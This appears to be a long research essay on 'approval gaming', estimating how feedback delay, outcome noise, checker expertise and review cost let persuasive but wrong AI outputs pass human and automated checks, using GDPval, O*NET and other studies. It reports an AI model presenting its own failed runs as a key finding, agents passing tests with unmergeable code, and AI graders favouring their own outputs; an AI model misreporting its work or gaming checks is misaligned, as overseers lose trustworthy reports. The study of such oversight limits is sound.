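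Within 18 months, people had detected about 65% of the frauds in ACFE's data, and the first Rome hospital had received half of its eventual claims. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of security flaws roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,501 days, which implies that developers had fixed about 31% of them within 18 months. If a contractor's fee became final after 90 days, developers would have fixed only 6% by then. These percentages include only errors that eventually surfaced, so the true chance of an error surfacing in that time is lower.

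### Where the list of errors comes from

In the tax example, the auditor knew about all ten errors, including those that staff had missed. Estimating a survival curve requires a complete list like that, and for most work nobody has one. ACFE's data, for example, omit undetected frauds entirely, so those frauds can't be treated as censored cases.

Przymus and colleagues partly avoided this problem because developers maintain several versions of the Linux kernel at once. A flaw found in one version may remain unfixed in another, where it counts as a censored case. This still leaves out flaws that nobody has found in any version. A flaw's severity had almost no bearing on how soon developers fixed it, so the ranking shouldn't be based on the assumption that serious errors surface first.

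Planting errors works for tax files or code reviews but is hard to justify for pension plans that clients will rely on. For those, it is better to draw a random sample of old outputs and give each one the best available check, which would turn up errors no one had noticed. This takes a lot of expert time, though a few hundred cases per domain might be enough to show whether known errors are most of the total or a small fraction.

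Insurers have a method that takes less work, which they use to set money aside for claims that nobody has filed yet. They look at how the number of claims from earlier years grew over time and project similar growth for recent years. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* applied this method to both of the hospital's records. It projected almost no further incident reports, because staff stop filing them four or five months after an event. Some incidents may still have gone unreported, since the projection covers only errors that a given channel would eventually pick up.

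Some errors also become impossible to discover, because the client dies, a new plan replaces the faulty one, or the legal deadline for a claim expires. Gurov had a similar problem with lines that developers rewrote before anyone deleted them. Such a line can be treated as censored, to estimate how fast the remaining lines disappear, or kept in the total as a line that nobody can ever delete, to estimate how many disappear in the end. The study meant to do the first, but Gurov's software did the second, which made some features look more protective than they were. For approval gaming, keeping undiscoverable errors in the total seems right, because an error that expires unnoticed has no consequences for its producer.

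### Time-span of discretion

In the 1950s, the Canadian psychoanalyst and organisational researcher Elliott Jaques tried to measure something close to feedback delay while working with the Glacier Metal Company in London. He wanted one yardstick for the level of responsibility in any job, from machine operator to managing director. *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956) introduced his measure, the time-span of discretion, and later books refined it. It is roughly the longest time that someone could keep doing slightly substandard work before their manager could be sure of it.

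To find a job's time-span, an interviewer asks the manager which tasks the job includes and how the manager would discover slightly substandard work on each. The time-span is the longest that this discovery would take for any of the tasks. A typist whose supervisor reads every letter before it goes out might have a time-span of a day, while an engineer whose design faults appear only in repair bills might have one of two years. Jaques also reported that people in jobs with equal time-spans named similar amounts as fair pay, whatever their occupation.

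The words "slightly substandard" matter here because small flaws can take much longer to show than large ones. A pension plan with contributions the client can't afford will fail within months, but one that assumes returns one percentage point too high could look fine for decades. A persuasive wrong output is much more likely to have the second kind of flaw.

The pay theory attracted the most criticism. The industrial sociologist Alan Fox, in *The Time-Span of Discretion Theory* (1966), doubted that one measure could explain people's sense of fair pay, and later tests gave mixed results. Other weaknesses matter more for measuring delay. The figure depends on the manager's account, and managers who overrate their own vigilance will report times that are too short. It is based only on the job's longest task, so one slow project can outweigh a hundred quick ones. It also changes when a new manager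 reads more closely, even if the work stays the same. Jaques later emphasised the target completion time of a person's longest task, which is easier to establish but doesn't measure feedback delay, since a ten-year building project can have a safety inspection every week.

The original question is still easy to ask about individual tasks: if this work became slightly worse today, when would you know? Comparing the answers with claims data in a few domains would show how far to trust them in other domains. Occupational surveys that ask workers about feedback would need the same comparison.

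### How many outcomes does it take?

Once outcomes arrive, noise determines how many of them someone needs before a rise in errors stands out from chance. Suppose an office compares two AI systems with error rates p₁ and p₂. The number of cases needed for each system is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 comes from setting the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%.

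Detecting a difference of two percentage points between two systems' error rates takes more cases when the rates are closer to 50%, because chance variation is greatest when an event happens about half the time. Telling 3% from 1% takes about 765 cases per system, telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,840, and telling 52% from 50% takes about 9,800.

An office that sees 200 cases a year and splits them evenly between the systems would need 38 years to collect 3,840 cases for each. If its errors took as long to surface and settle as the average malpractice claim against an American physician, the results for the final cases would arrive about three and a half years later, roughly 42 years after the start.

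Rare errors are easier to track than common ones only if the goal is to detect an absolute rise. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 cases per system, while detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes fewer than 200. Anyone ranking domains would have to specify whether they want to detect absolute or relative increases.

These figures also assume that the outcome reveals every error, which it often doesn't. Suppose that 30% of wrong plans turn out badly, and so do 10% of right ones, because of bad luck. If the share of wrong plans rises from 10% to 12%, the share of bad outcomes rises only from 12% to 12.4%. Detecting that rise takes about 105,000 cases per system, which would take the office more than a thousand years to collect. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. In this example, noise shrinks the gap from 2 percentage points to 0.4, so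 detecting it takes about 27 times as many cases.

This suggests a way to measure outcome noise. Have experts judge a sample of old outputs as right or wrong without seeing how they turned out, then compare the share of bad outcomes in the two groups. The smaller the difference, the noisier the domain. (Experts who grade AI work also disagree with each other, which is noise in the check itself.)

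Outcomes that share a cause carry less information than the same number of independent outcomes. Developers add and remove lines of code in batches, and Gurov found that treating the lines as independent made the statistical uncertainty look 2.4 to 19 times too small. Pension plans from the same year depend on the same markets. If the correlation between their outcomes is just 0.05, 200 plans carry about as much information as 18 independent ones (200 / (1 + 199 × 0.05)). Running both systems in the same years removes much of this problem, because a market crash affects them equally.

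Unlike a single office, a vendor can overcome a lot of the noise by pooling cases from its customers. With 200 offices as customers, it would see 40,000 cases a year and could collect the original 7,680 in ten weeks. It would still have to wait years for the claims, and may well have replaced the system by then.

### Where human experts learn, and where they don't

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They think an experienced fire commander can often tell that a building is about to collapse, because there are signs and the commander has seen many fires. They trust a trader's feeling about a stock much less, because the price should already reflect any public information that would predict its future.

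People can develop skill even when outcomes are noisy. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a highly valid environment, even though good players lose many hands, because players get better at spotting favourable bets with practice. A poker player can see hundreds of results in an evening, while a pension adviser, whose results are similarly affected by luck, may see only a few dozen complete results in a career.

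The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in a 1992 review, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. Experts performed well in fields including livestock judging, astronomy, chess, mathematics, accounting, grain inspection and insurance analysis. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The features that separated the groups included predictable outcomes, good feedback and the stability of what people had to judge. For example, a soil sample is more stable than a patient's state of mind.

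This is already a rough ranking of domains, but ranking by profession averages out important differences between tasks. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors can be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule.

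Shanteau's list of weak performers might indicate where AI errors will pass, since people who have learned little from outcomes seem likely to approve confident but wrong answers. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students. They also report that people who feel 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

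An expert can learn badly even in a field where the outcomes are on record. An admissions officer may never hear what became of most of the students they admitted, although the university holds all of their grades. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, as Kahneman and Klein recount. That comparison required records of the outcomes. An auditor with the same records could test an AI system on old cases in an afternoon by comparing its predictions with what happened, however long the outcomes originally took.

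Such a test can't score predictions about rejected applicants, because universities have no grades for them. An AI system may also have seen the outcomes of old cases during training. The method suits predictions better than advice, because nobody knows how a client would have fared under a plan they didn't follow.

People can also perform poorly for reasons that needn't affect an automated checker. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and these models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians applied their rules inconsistently from case to case, so a program that applied the same rules consistently would already be a better checker.

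Recognising an answer can be much easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks for one word linked to "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky", but almost everyone accepts it once they see it. In domains like this, plenty of people may be able to check work that few can do well.

Conversely, the median expense fraud in ACFE's data lasted 18 months, even though accountants are on Shanteau's list of strong performers. Expertise doesn't help catch fraud if the expert isn't looking for it.

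Long-range political forecasting is a harder case. In a 15-year study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at it than people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. Bad forecasts eventually prove wrong, but there are no skilled forecasts to choose instead. The correct answer is that nobody knows, and a client who came for a forecast may not pay for that.

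## Who can check the work, and what does a check cost?

A client who can't wait for an outcome can pay someone to check the work now. The price depends on how long a check takes and how many people can do it. The widest set of figures on checking time comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project that compares AI systems with professionals. It covers 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers and personal financial advisers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. All of them involve working mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, a finished piece of work and often reference files.

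For 220 of these tasks, OpenAI paid other experts in the same occupation to compare the human's work with AI versions. Each grader received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained the ranking in writing. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

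A review took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task took 404 minutes. At the median wage for each occupation, the review cost $86 and the work cost $361.

### The checking-to-doing ratio

By these figures, checking the work takes 0.27 times as long as doing it and costs 0.24 times as much. Checking and doing are priced at the same wages, so the lower cost ratio suggests that better-paid work is somewhat quicker to check, relative to the time it takes to do.

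These ratios are rough. The paper's summary statistics give a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, instead of 6.7, which would lower the time ratio to 0.19. Software timed the reviews, but professionals estimated their own working times, and reviewers corrected obvious mistakes in those estimates. Graders also had to read an unfamiliar request and its files first, which a manager who had commissioned the work could skip.

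The ratio for each occupation would be far more useful for ranking domains than the average. GDPval breaks down win rates by occupation but gives review time as a single average. OpenAI timed the individual reviews, so it could presumably publish the breakdown, although five tasks per occupation would make it noisy.

The ratio shows whether it is worth giving a task to an AI system and checking the result. Whether anyone will pay for the check depends more on its price and the stakes. The 220 tasks were worth between $13 and $4,114 each, so at the average ratio a check would cost about $3 for the least valuable task and nearly $1,000 for the most valuable.

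### Try once, then fix it

Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much an AI model saves an expert who tries it once, reviews the output, and redoes the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. The expected time is

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time a human takes to do the task, and w is the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work to the human's.

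OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time. The expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result and, in the other 61% of cases, 404 minutes redoing the task, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. Including the model's time, the total is about 360 minutes instead of 404, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast.

| Model | Win rate | Speed without review | Speed with review and redoing | Cost saving with review and redoing |
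| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

Under this formula, trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H. Because M is tiny, this threshold is almost equal to the checking-to-doing ratio, R / H. GPT-4o won less than 27% of the time, so using it slowed the expert down. If the expert still reviewed everything, even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast.

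Models have improved a lot since then. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* reports that the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. If a tie is good enough, and reviewing and redoing a task take as long as before, redoing the failures would take an average of 105 minutes per task, slightly less than the review. Skipping the review would then be the obvious way to save more time.

The formula leaves out wrong approvals. Suppose, for simplicity, that every GPT-5 output that didn't win was wrong, and that the expert approved 40% of these. The expert would then redo fewer tasks, and the average time would fall to about 261 minutes. The apparent speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.5 times, but the expert would have approved a wrong output on 24% of tasks. Careless reviewing therefore makes the savings look larger. Patwardhan and colleagues also warn that their estimate leaves out the cost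 of catastrophic mistakes.

### What a preference leaves out

A grader who prefers one financial plan to another hasn't established that either is right, since both could assume returns that are too high. The losing plan may also be usable. When OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing outputs, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert preferred GPT-5's version. Reviewing the winning outputs in the same way would be more informative about approval gaming, since false approvals would be among them.

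The graders' written reasons support the same conclusion. In the later conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these reasons into types of failure. Graders cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of each model's outputs, and generally cited missing content and broken formatting more often. But these percentages count only errors that a grader noticed and mentioned, so they would exclude a wrong figure that every grader believed.

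Presentation alone can also change preferences. A longer prompt for GPT-5, mostly about layout and file formats, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Clients benefit from readable slides, so this isn't gaming in itself, but it shows that approval can rise without the content necessarily becoming more accurate.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other didn't. Graders choosing between the two outputs at random would agree half the time. If one output in each pair was better and graders made mistakes independently, 71% agreement would mean that each grader picked the better output about 82% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because graders agree more often by chance when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, and two graders who picked the human's work at random 87.5%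 of the time would agree in 78% of cases.

Review time can be shorter than the time needed to find a hidden error, because a grader can stop once they have a preference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models on its staff's regular work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would see an interesting result. To find the mistake, they would have to open the failed runs or already suspect the limit.

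Checking and fixing can also take longer than doing the work from scratch. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier round of tests in which a researcher found that an AI-written article looked fine on the surface. But it had so many problems of style and accuracy that rewriting it seemed easier, so for that task "fix it" in the formula means starting again.

Different checks of the same work can give very different results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make changes to real software projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Its reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one.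 Checking whether a change passes the tests takes much less work than checking whether it is ready to merge.

### Lay and expert checkers

OpenAI used only experienced professionals as graders, so GDPval can't show what cheaper graders would have missed. Extra time may not make up for a lack of expertise. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked specialists to write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people with a doctorate in the subject, or studying for one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

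Choosing between four plausible answers is closer to checking an answer than to producing one, so the error rates of 35% and 66% give some idea of how much expertise helps a checker. The gap is probably larger than in ordinary work, because the questions were meant to be ones that outsiders couldn't answer by searching.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people without medical expertise a mix of answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and sorted the AI-written ones by accuracy. The participants evidently couldn't see the difference in accuracy that the doctors saw, because they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own.

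A ranking needs false approval rates for lay and expert checkers on the same AI outputs, but neither study gives both. In the earlier toy model, gaming can be worthwhile only if the extra effort of being correct, as a share of the reward, exceeds the gap between the checker's approval rates for right and wrong outputs. Suppose a lay checker and an expert both approve 90% of correct outputs, but the lay checker approves 70% of persuasive wrong ones and the expert 30%. The gap is then 0.2 for the lay checker and 0.6 for the expert. If being correct takes extra effort worth 40% of the reward, gaming can be worthwhile with the lay checker but not with the expert.

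The lay checker could still look like better value. If 30% of outputs are wrong, a $15 lay check works out to about $167 per error caught, and an $86 expert check to about $410. A manager who minimises the cost per error caught would hire the lay checker, who would miss more than twice as many errors as the expert would.

Experts also differ in how harshly they judge. Evans (2026) reports in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. Senior social scientists were the most critical. Evans thinks their scepticism is justified, because the models did worst in fields where interpretation depends on context and theories keep changing. Harsh checkers are not necessarily accurate, though, because one who rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero but also rejects all the good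 work.

### When output grows faster than checking

Even if a check is affordable, there may not be enough checkers. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, has a simple equation for the share of outputs that get checked:

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

Here m is the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume, V is the human checking time available, κ is the human time each output needs, and G is the number of outputs. The "min" caps the share at 100%.

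Gan gives an example in which machines can check 20% of outputs (m = 0.2) and there are enough people to check half of the rest. In a firm with 100 outputs a day, machines check 20 and people check 40, so 60% are checked. If AI doubles the output to 200, machines check 40 but people still check only 40, and the checked share falls to 40%. With further growth it would fall towards 20%. If machines could do all of the checking, it would stay at 100% however much the firm produced.

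GDPval's figures imply that it would take about 24 experts to check everything one copy of GPT-5 could produce. A review takes an expert 109 minutes, so one expert can check four or five outputs in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 takes 4.5 minutes per task, so one copy working through tasks one after another would produce about 107 outputs in the same eight hours.

The checked share is close to the second factor in the detection probability, which is whether someone looks. Gan states that the equation describes a limit on capacity and doesn't cover the error rate of unchecked outputs or which outputs people choose to check. The false approval rate has to be added separately. If checks pass 40% of wrong outputs and the firm accepts everything it doesn't check, it accepts 64% of wrong outputs when the checked share is 60%, and 76% when the share falls to 40%.

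Overloaded checkers may make each check less thorough instead of doing fewer checks. Gan looked at ICLR, a large AI conference where the number of submissions has grown. Papers have received about four reviews each since 2021, but reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. In terms of the equation, the conference kept φ steady by reducing κ. This may not have harmed its decisions. The link between review scores and later citations changed no differently for papers based on proofs than for papers based on benchmarks, though reviewers had to read both kinds themselves.

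The number of checkers could eventually fall too, as automation removes the routine work that trains new experts. Gan expects this effect to appear only when the affected beginners would have become senior experts, but hasn't tested it.

### Do AI checkers lower the cost?

An AI checker can check every output, which can outweigh a higher error rate. An expert who passes only 10% of wrong answers, but has time to check only 40% of outputs, lets through 64% of wrong answers if the rest go unchecked. The AI checker that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems would let through fewer. If training against that checker raised its false approval rate to 70%, the expert would be the better choice.

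OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This five-point gap understates the difference in accuracy because the experts also make mistakes. If experts pick the better output 82% of the time, and we again assume independent mistakes, 66% agreement implies that the automated grader picks it about 75% of the time. Its error rate would then be 25%, compared with 18% for the experts.

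The grader also agreed less with experts on the outputs of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. A developer who used such a grader to train its next model would be relying on it where it agrees least with experts. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when a task needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI recommends human experts as the main method of grading.

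Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. If a model can't tell that another analysis is better than its own, asking it to check its work before submission will catch some slips but probably not errors of judgement.

High benchmark scores don't remove the need for human review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

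Research is hard for AI to check because so much of its quality is a matter of judgement. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to an evaluation's setup can produce very different verdicts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an AI system for reviewing papers can't be trusted on its own. It also reports that reviewers found three kinds of failure when they examined the material behind each paper as well, which takes more work.

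Evans found that AI judges agreed only weakly with scientists about research ideas. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted them up to 27% better than leading models did, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This makes expert approval easier to predict without making correctness easier to establish. The model may also have learned the experts' biases, since these scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own.

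In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham is more optimistic. He suggests that language models may be better referees than authors, and predicts that people will attach machine-checked lists to their documents. A tax return could come with a check against each tax rule, and a legal memo with a check of its citations. These lists are useful because they break a vague question about quality into parts that a second system can look up, but they don't cover whether the memo's argument would persuade a judge.

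Cunningham also offers a small model in which a reader sees only the sum of a document's quality and its polish. Polish used to be a fair sign of quality because careful people tended to supply both. Readers learn less from a good-looking document if AI makes polish easy to produce, but they no longer need that sign if AI makes quality easy to observe directly. AI is doing both, and which effect is stronger probably varies by domain.

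### Where machine checks are sound

In formal mathematics, the second effect is much stronger. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Barring a bug in that program, a proof with a gap doesn't pass. Running the check takes no expertise and very little effort, and m is 1 in Gan's equation. A wrong proof gets no reward, however persuasive it is, so training harder on this reward should produce more correct proofs.

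People still have to check the statement being proved. Suppose someone asks for a sorting function with a formal proof that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement also has to require that the output contains exactly the items in the input. Reading such a statement is far quicker than reading a long proof, but it still takes someone who knows what the client wanted.

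Cunningham distinguishes between work that is easy to verify and work that is hard to verify within domains as well as between them. For example, it is easy to verify that code passes a specific test or that a formal proof is correct, but hard to verify that code fulfils its specification or that a proof written in ordinary prose is correct. A single verification cost for "mathematics" or "programming" would average over these differences, much as ranking by profession averages over an auditor's strengths and weaknesses.

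A program could also check part of a pension plan in seconds. It could confirm that each year's contribution stays within the tax limits and that the projected balance follows from the assumed return. But it has nothing to check the assumed return against, so an expert would still have to notice any error there.

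## What can occupational task databases measure?

The figures on delay and checking time cover only a few kinds of work. GDPval has 44 occupations, and the records of errors come mostly from software, medicine and fraud. Ranking domains across the economy would require comparable figures for hundreds of them. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database has survey data of this breadth, and researchers have begun using AI models to rate its tasks on properties the surveys don't cover.

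### Tasks, activities and context

The current release, O*NET 31.0, came out in August 2026 and lists 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements. Each statement briefly describes something people in one occupation do, such as computing the tax a client owes. Workers and occupational experts rate how important, relevant and frequent each task is. Researchers who score individual tasks usually average the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to more important tasks.

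A task statement belongs to one occupation, while a work activity can apply to many. The database has 41 general, 332 intermediate and 2,087 detailed activities, and it links tasks to the detailed ones. Detailed activities may suit a ranking of domains better than occupations do. An occupation score averages over very different tasks, which is also a weakness of Shanteau's lists of professions. A detailed activity groups similar tasks from different occupations, although these tasks may still have different checkers.

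O*NET's work context category describes the conditions of a job in 57 elements. In 2021, 30 of the context elements concerned physical conditions and 13 concerned the structure of the job, such as the worker's freedom to make decisions.

Most of these ratings come from surveys. According to O*NET survey documents from 2008, each surveyed worker completes only one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or work context, plus a section on their own occupation's tasks. So the people who rate how much checking a job involves are generally not the people who rate how serious its errors are. O*NET's *Work Context* table includes a sample size, a standard error and a 95% confidence interval for its ratings, which is more than most AI-rated scores include. However, the ratings can be several years old. The August 2026 release updated 208 of the 912 occupations with survey data, and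 at that pace updating all of them would take more than four annual releases.

### Which items bear on the four properties?

| Property | Closest information in O*NET | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback delay | None | Time until an error shows |
| Outcome noise | None | How far luck affects results |
| Checker expertise | Required knowledge, education, training and experience | Expertise needed to check the work rather than do it |
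| Verification cost | Importance of evaluating compliance with standards, judging quality and inspecting | Time and money needed to check this occupation's own output |

The O*NET 31.0 data dictionary has no table on outcomes, and no work context element records how long results take to arrive or how much they depend on luck. The frequency ratings help a little with noise because they show how often a worker does a task, and so roughly how fast cases accumulate. They don't show how many cases it would take to detect a difference amid the noise.

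Several O*NET context elements concern the stakes, including the consequence of error, the importance of being exact or accurate, and the impact of decisions on co-workers or company results. For the consequence of error, workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that wasn't readily correctable. The rating would be high for both a surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient and an air traffic controller who misdirects a plane, although the first error may take years to come to light and the second a few minutes. In the earlier toy model, this item provides some information about the penalty (F) but almost none about the detection probability (d).

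The item on evaluating compliance with standards covers the checking that workers do, so it is not a measure of how checkable their own work is. Tax inspectors should rate it highly because they check other people's returns, but that rating wouldn't show who could check the inspectors' work or how much time and money that would take.

Required preparation has a similar problem. The database sorts occupations into job zones by the education, experience and training needed to do the work, and in February 2026 it moved from five zones to four. Checking the work may take much less preparation, as with the word puzzle that few people solve but almost everyone can mark.

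A later O*NET release may come closer to measuring feedback and verification. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) describes a plan to expand work context from 57 elements to 81. The additions include electronic performance monitoring, which is relevant to whether anyone looks at the work, and "work design characteristics". Surveys of work design often include an item on whether the job itself shows people how well they are doing. A similar item in O*NET would give some information about feedback, though it would probably combine how soon the feedback arrives with how clear it is.

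The Department's plans for AI measures don't include a rating of how easily someone could tell whether AI had done the work correctly. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data, and proposed 16 new indices. Most of these rate whether AI could automate some part of a job or help a person do it. Others rate whether AI has the knowledge or skill that a job requires, or whether a skill is related to AI.

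### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides the closest existing measure. It estimates how feasible it is to train an AI system on each task by reinforcement learning (RL), using an earlier O*NET release with 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did the main rating, and two other models repeated it.

The model receives each task statement with its occupation, because the same words can describe different work. Drafting correspondence, for example, is routine for a legal secretary but strategic for a chief executive. The model first decides whether the task requires a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero and the rating stops, which happened for 43.9% of tasks. Otherwise the model describes the task, predicts which rating will be lowest, and then gives eight ratings from 1 to 10, writing a short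 justification before each one.

| Rating | What a 1 means | What a 10 means | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification method | Only rare experts can judge it, and they disagree | A program gives a definite verdict | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit or physical | All the information is in digital form | 5.8 |
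| Task variability | Every case is different | Every case has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other | A single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback density | Rare, delayed and only about the whole | Immediate and specific to each step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Proprietary screens that can't be scripted | Text, code or a direct machine interface | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | Nothing to inspect afterwards | A self-contained product that someone can grade | 6.6 |

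The task's score is the average of the eight ratings (S̄), rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

RL = (S̄ − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. The weights hardly matter, since weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.9995.

Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5), payroll clerks (75.2), order clerks (74.3) and statistical assistants (72.0). The rest of the top ten, all above 70, are travel agents, tax preparers, credit clerks, insurance claims clerks and data warehousing specialists. Among broad occupational groups, computer and mathematical work averages 56.1, office and administrative support 53.2, and business and finance 50.4. Construction averages 7.6, farming, fishing and forestry 11.0, and installation and maintenance 11.7. Forty-seven occupations score exactly zero, including dishwashers and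 stonemasons.

### Reading the index backwards

A low score does not reliably predict approval gaming, because work can lack a good training signal even when its results are easy to check. Dishwashers score zero because their work is physical, so treating low scores as a forecast would rank them as most prone to gaming, even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean.

Removing physical tasks doesn't solve the problem, since a digital task can score low because it is hard to simulate, varies a lot or involves awkward software. Two tasks can also get the same score when one is easy to check and the other is hard. Suppose one task gets 2 for both verification and feedback and 8 for everything else, while another gets 10 for both and mostly 5s, with two 6s, for the rest. Both average 6.5 and score 61.

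The scoring method uses psychotherapy outcomes as an example of contested professional judgement, but mental health counsellors and family therapists score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. Physical work lowers the median so much that a mostly non-physical job can score above it even with poor verification.

High scores don't guarantee that the checks are sound either. Under its instructions, the model must consider AI judges, grading rubrics and methods that may plausibly arrive within five years. A legal memo can get a higher verification rating because an AI judge could grade it, even if the judge would miss a persuasive error. The training reward may be easy to game for some of the work that looks easy to train on.

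Gaming also requires optimisation pressure, which is probably strongest on the tasks at the top of the index, where training is easiest. In a low-scoring domain, a developer may do no targeted training, so outputs might be wrong without having been selected for looking right. Using low scores to predict gaming therefore assumes that they come mostly from weak checks and that people's approval still shapes the outputs.

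These assumptions seem most reasonable for work that people already give to language models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with a 2024 measure by Eloundou and colleagues, who assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. When only non-physical tasks are counted, occupations that score high on the 2024 measure but low for training include physicists, biochemists, medical scientists, editors, and writers and authors. A model can save time in these jobs, but its output is hard to verify or the work is hard to simulate. If the index can help predict approval gaming, these occupations are better candidates for it than those at the very bottom of the index.

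### Can AI raters tell delay from checkability?

Verification method and feedback density, the two of the eight ratings that sound close to what a ranking needs, are nearly the same rating in practice. They correlate at 0.92 across the 10,045 non-physical tasks, the highest correlation of any pair.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most variation. A single component explains 69.0% of the variation in the eight ratings. A second explains 13.2% and consists almost entirely of tool access, which has little to do with the other ratings. Without tool access, the first component would explain about 79% of the variation in the remaining seven. Those seven ratings therefore mostly reflect a single judgment by the AI rater of how suitable each task is for training.

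Some of this overlap is probably real. If a program can check an output, it can usually do so at once, which gives immediate feedback during training. But the real outcome may come much later. A simulated tax office could mark a return in a second, years before any real audit. The rating also combines rare, delayed and unspecific feedback into a single scale, so it cannot record the exact delay even when that is known.

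The overlap could also be a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression influences each rating. The model gives all eight ratings in one response, after reading one sentence about the task. A sentence about preparing tax returns contains nothing about when errors are discovered, so the model has to rely on whatever it associates with tax work.

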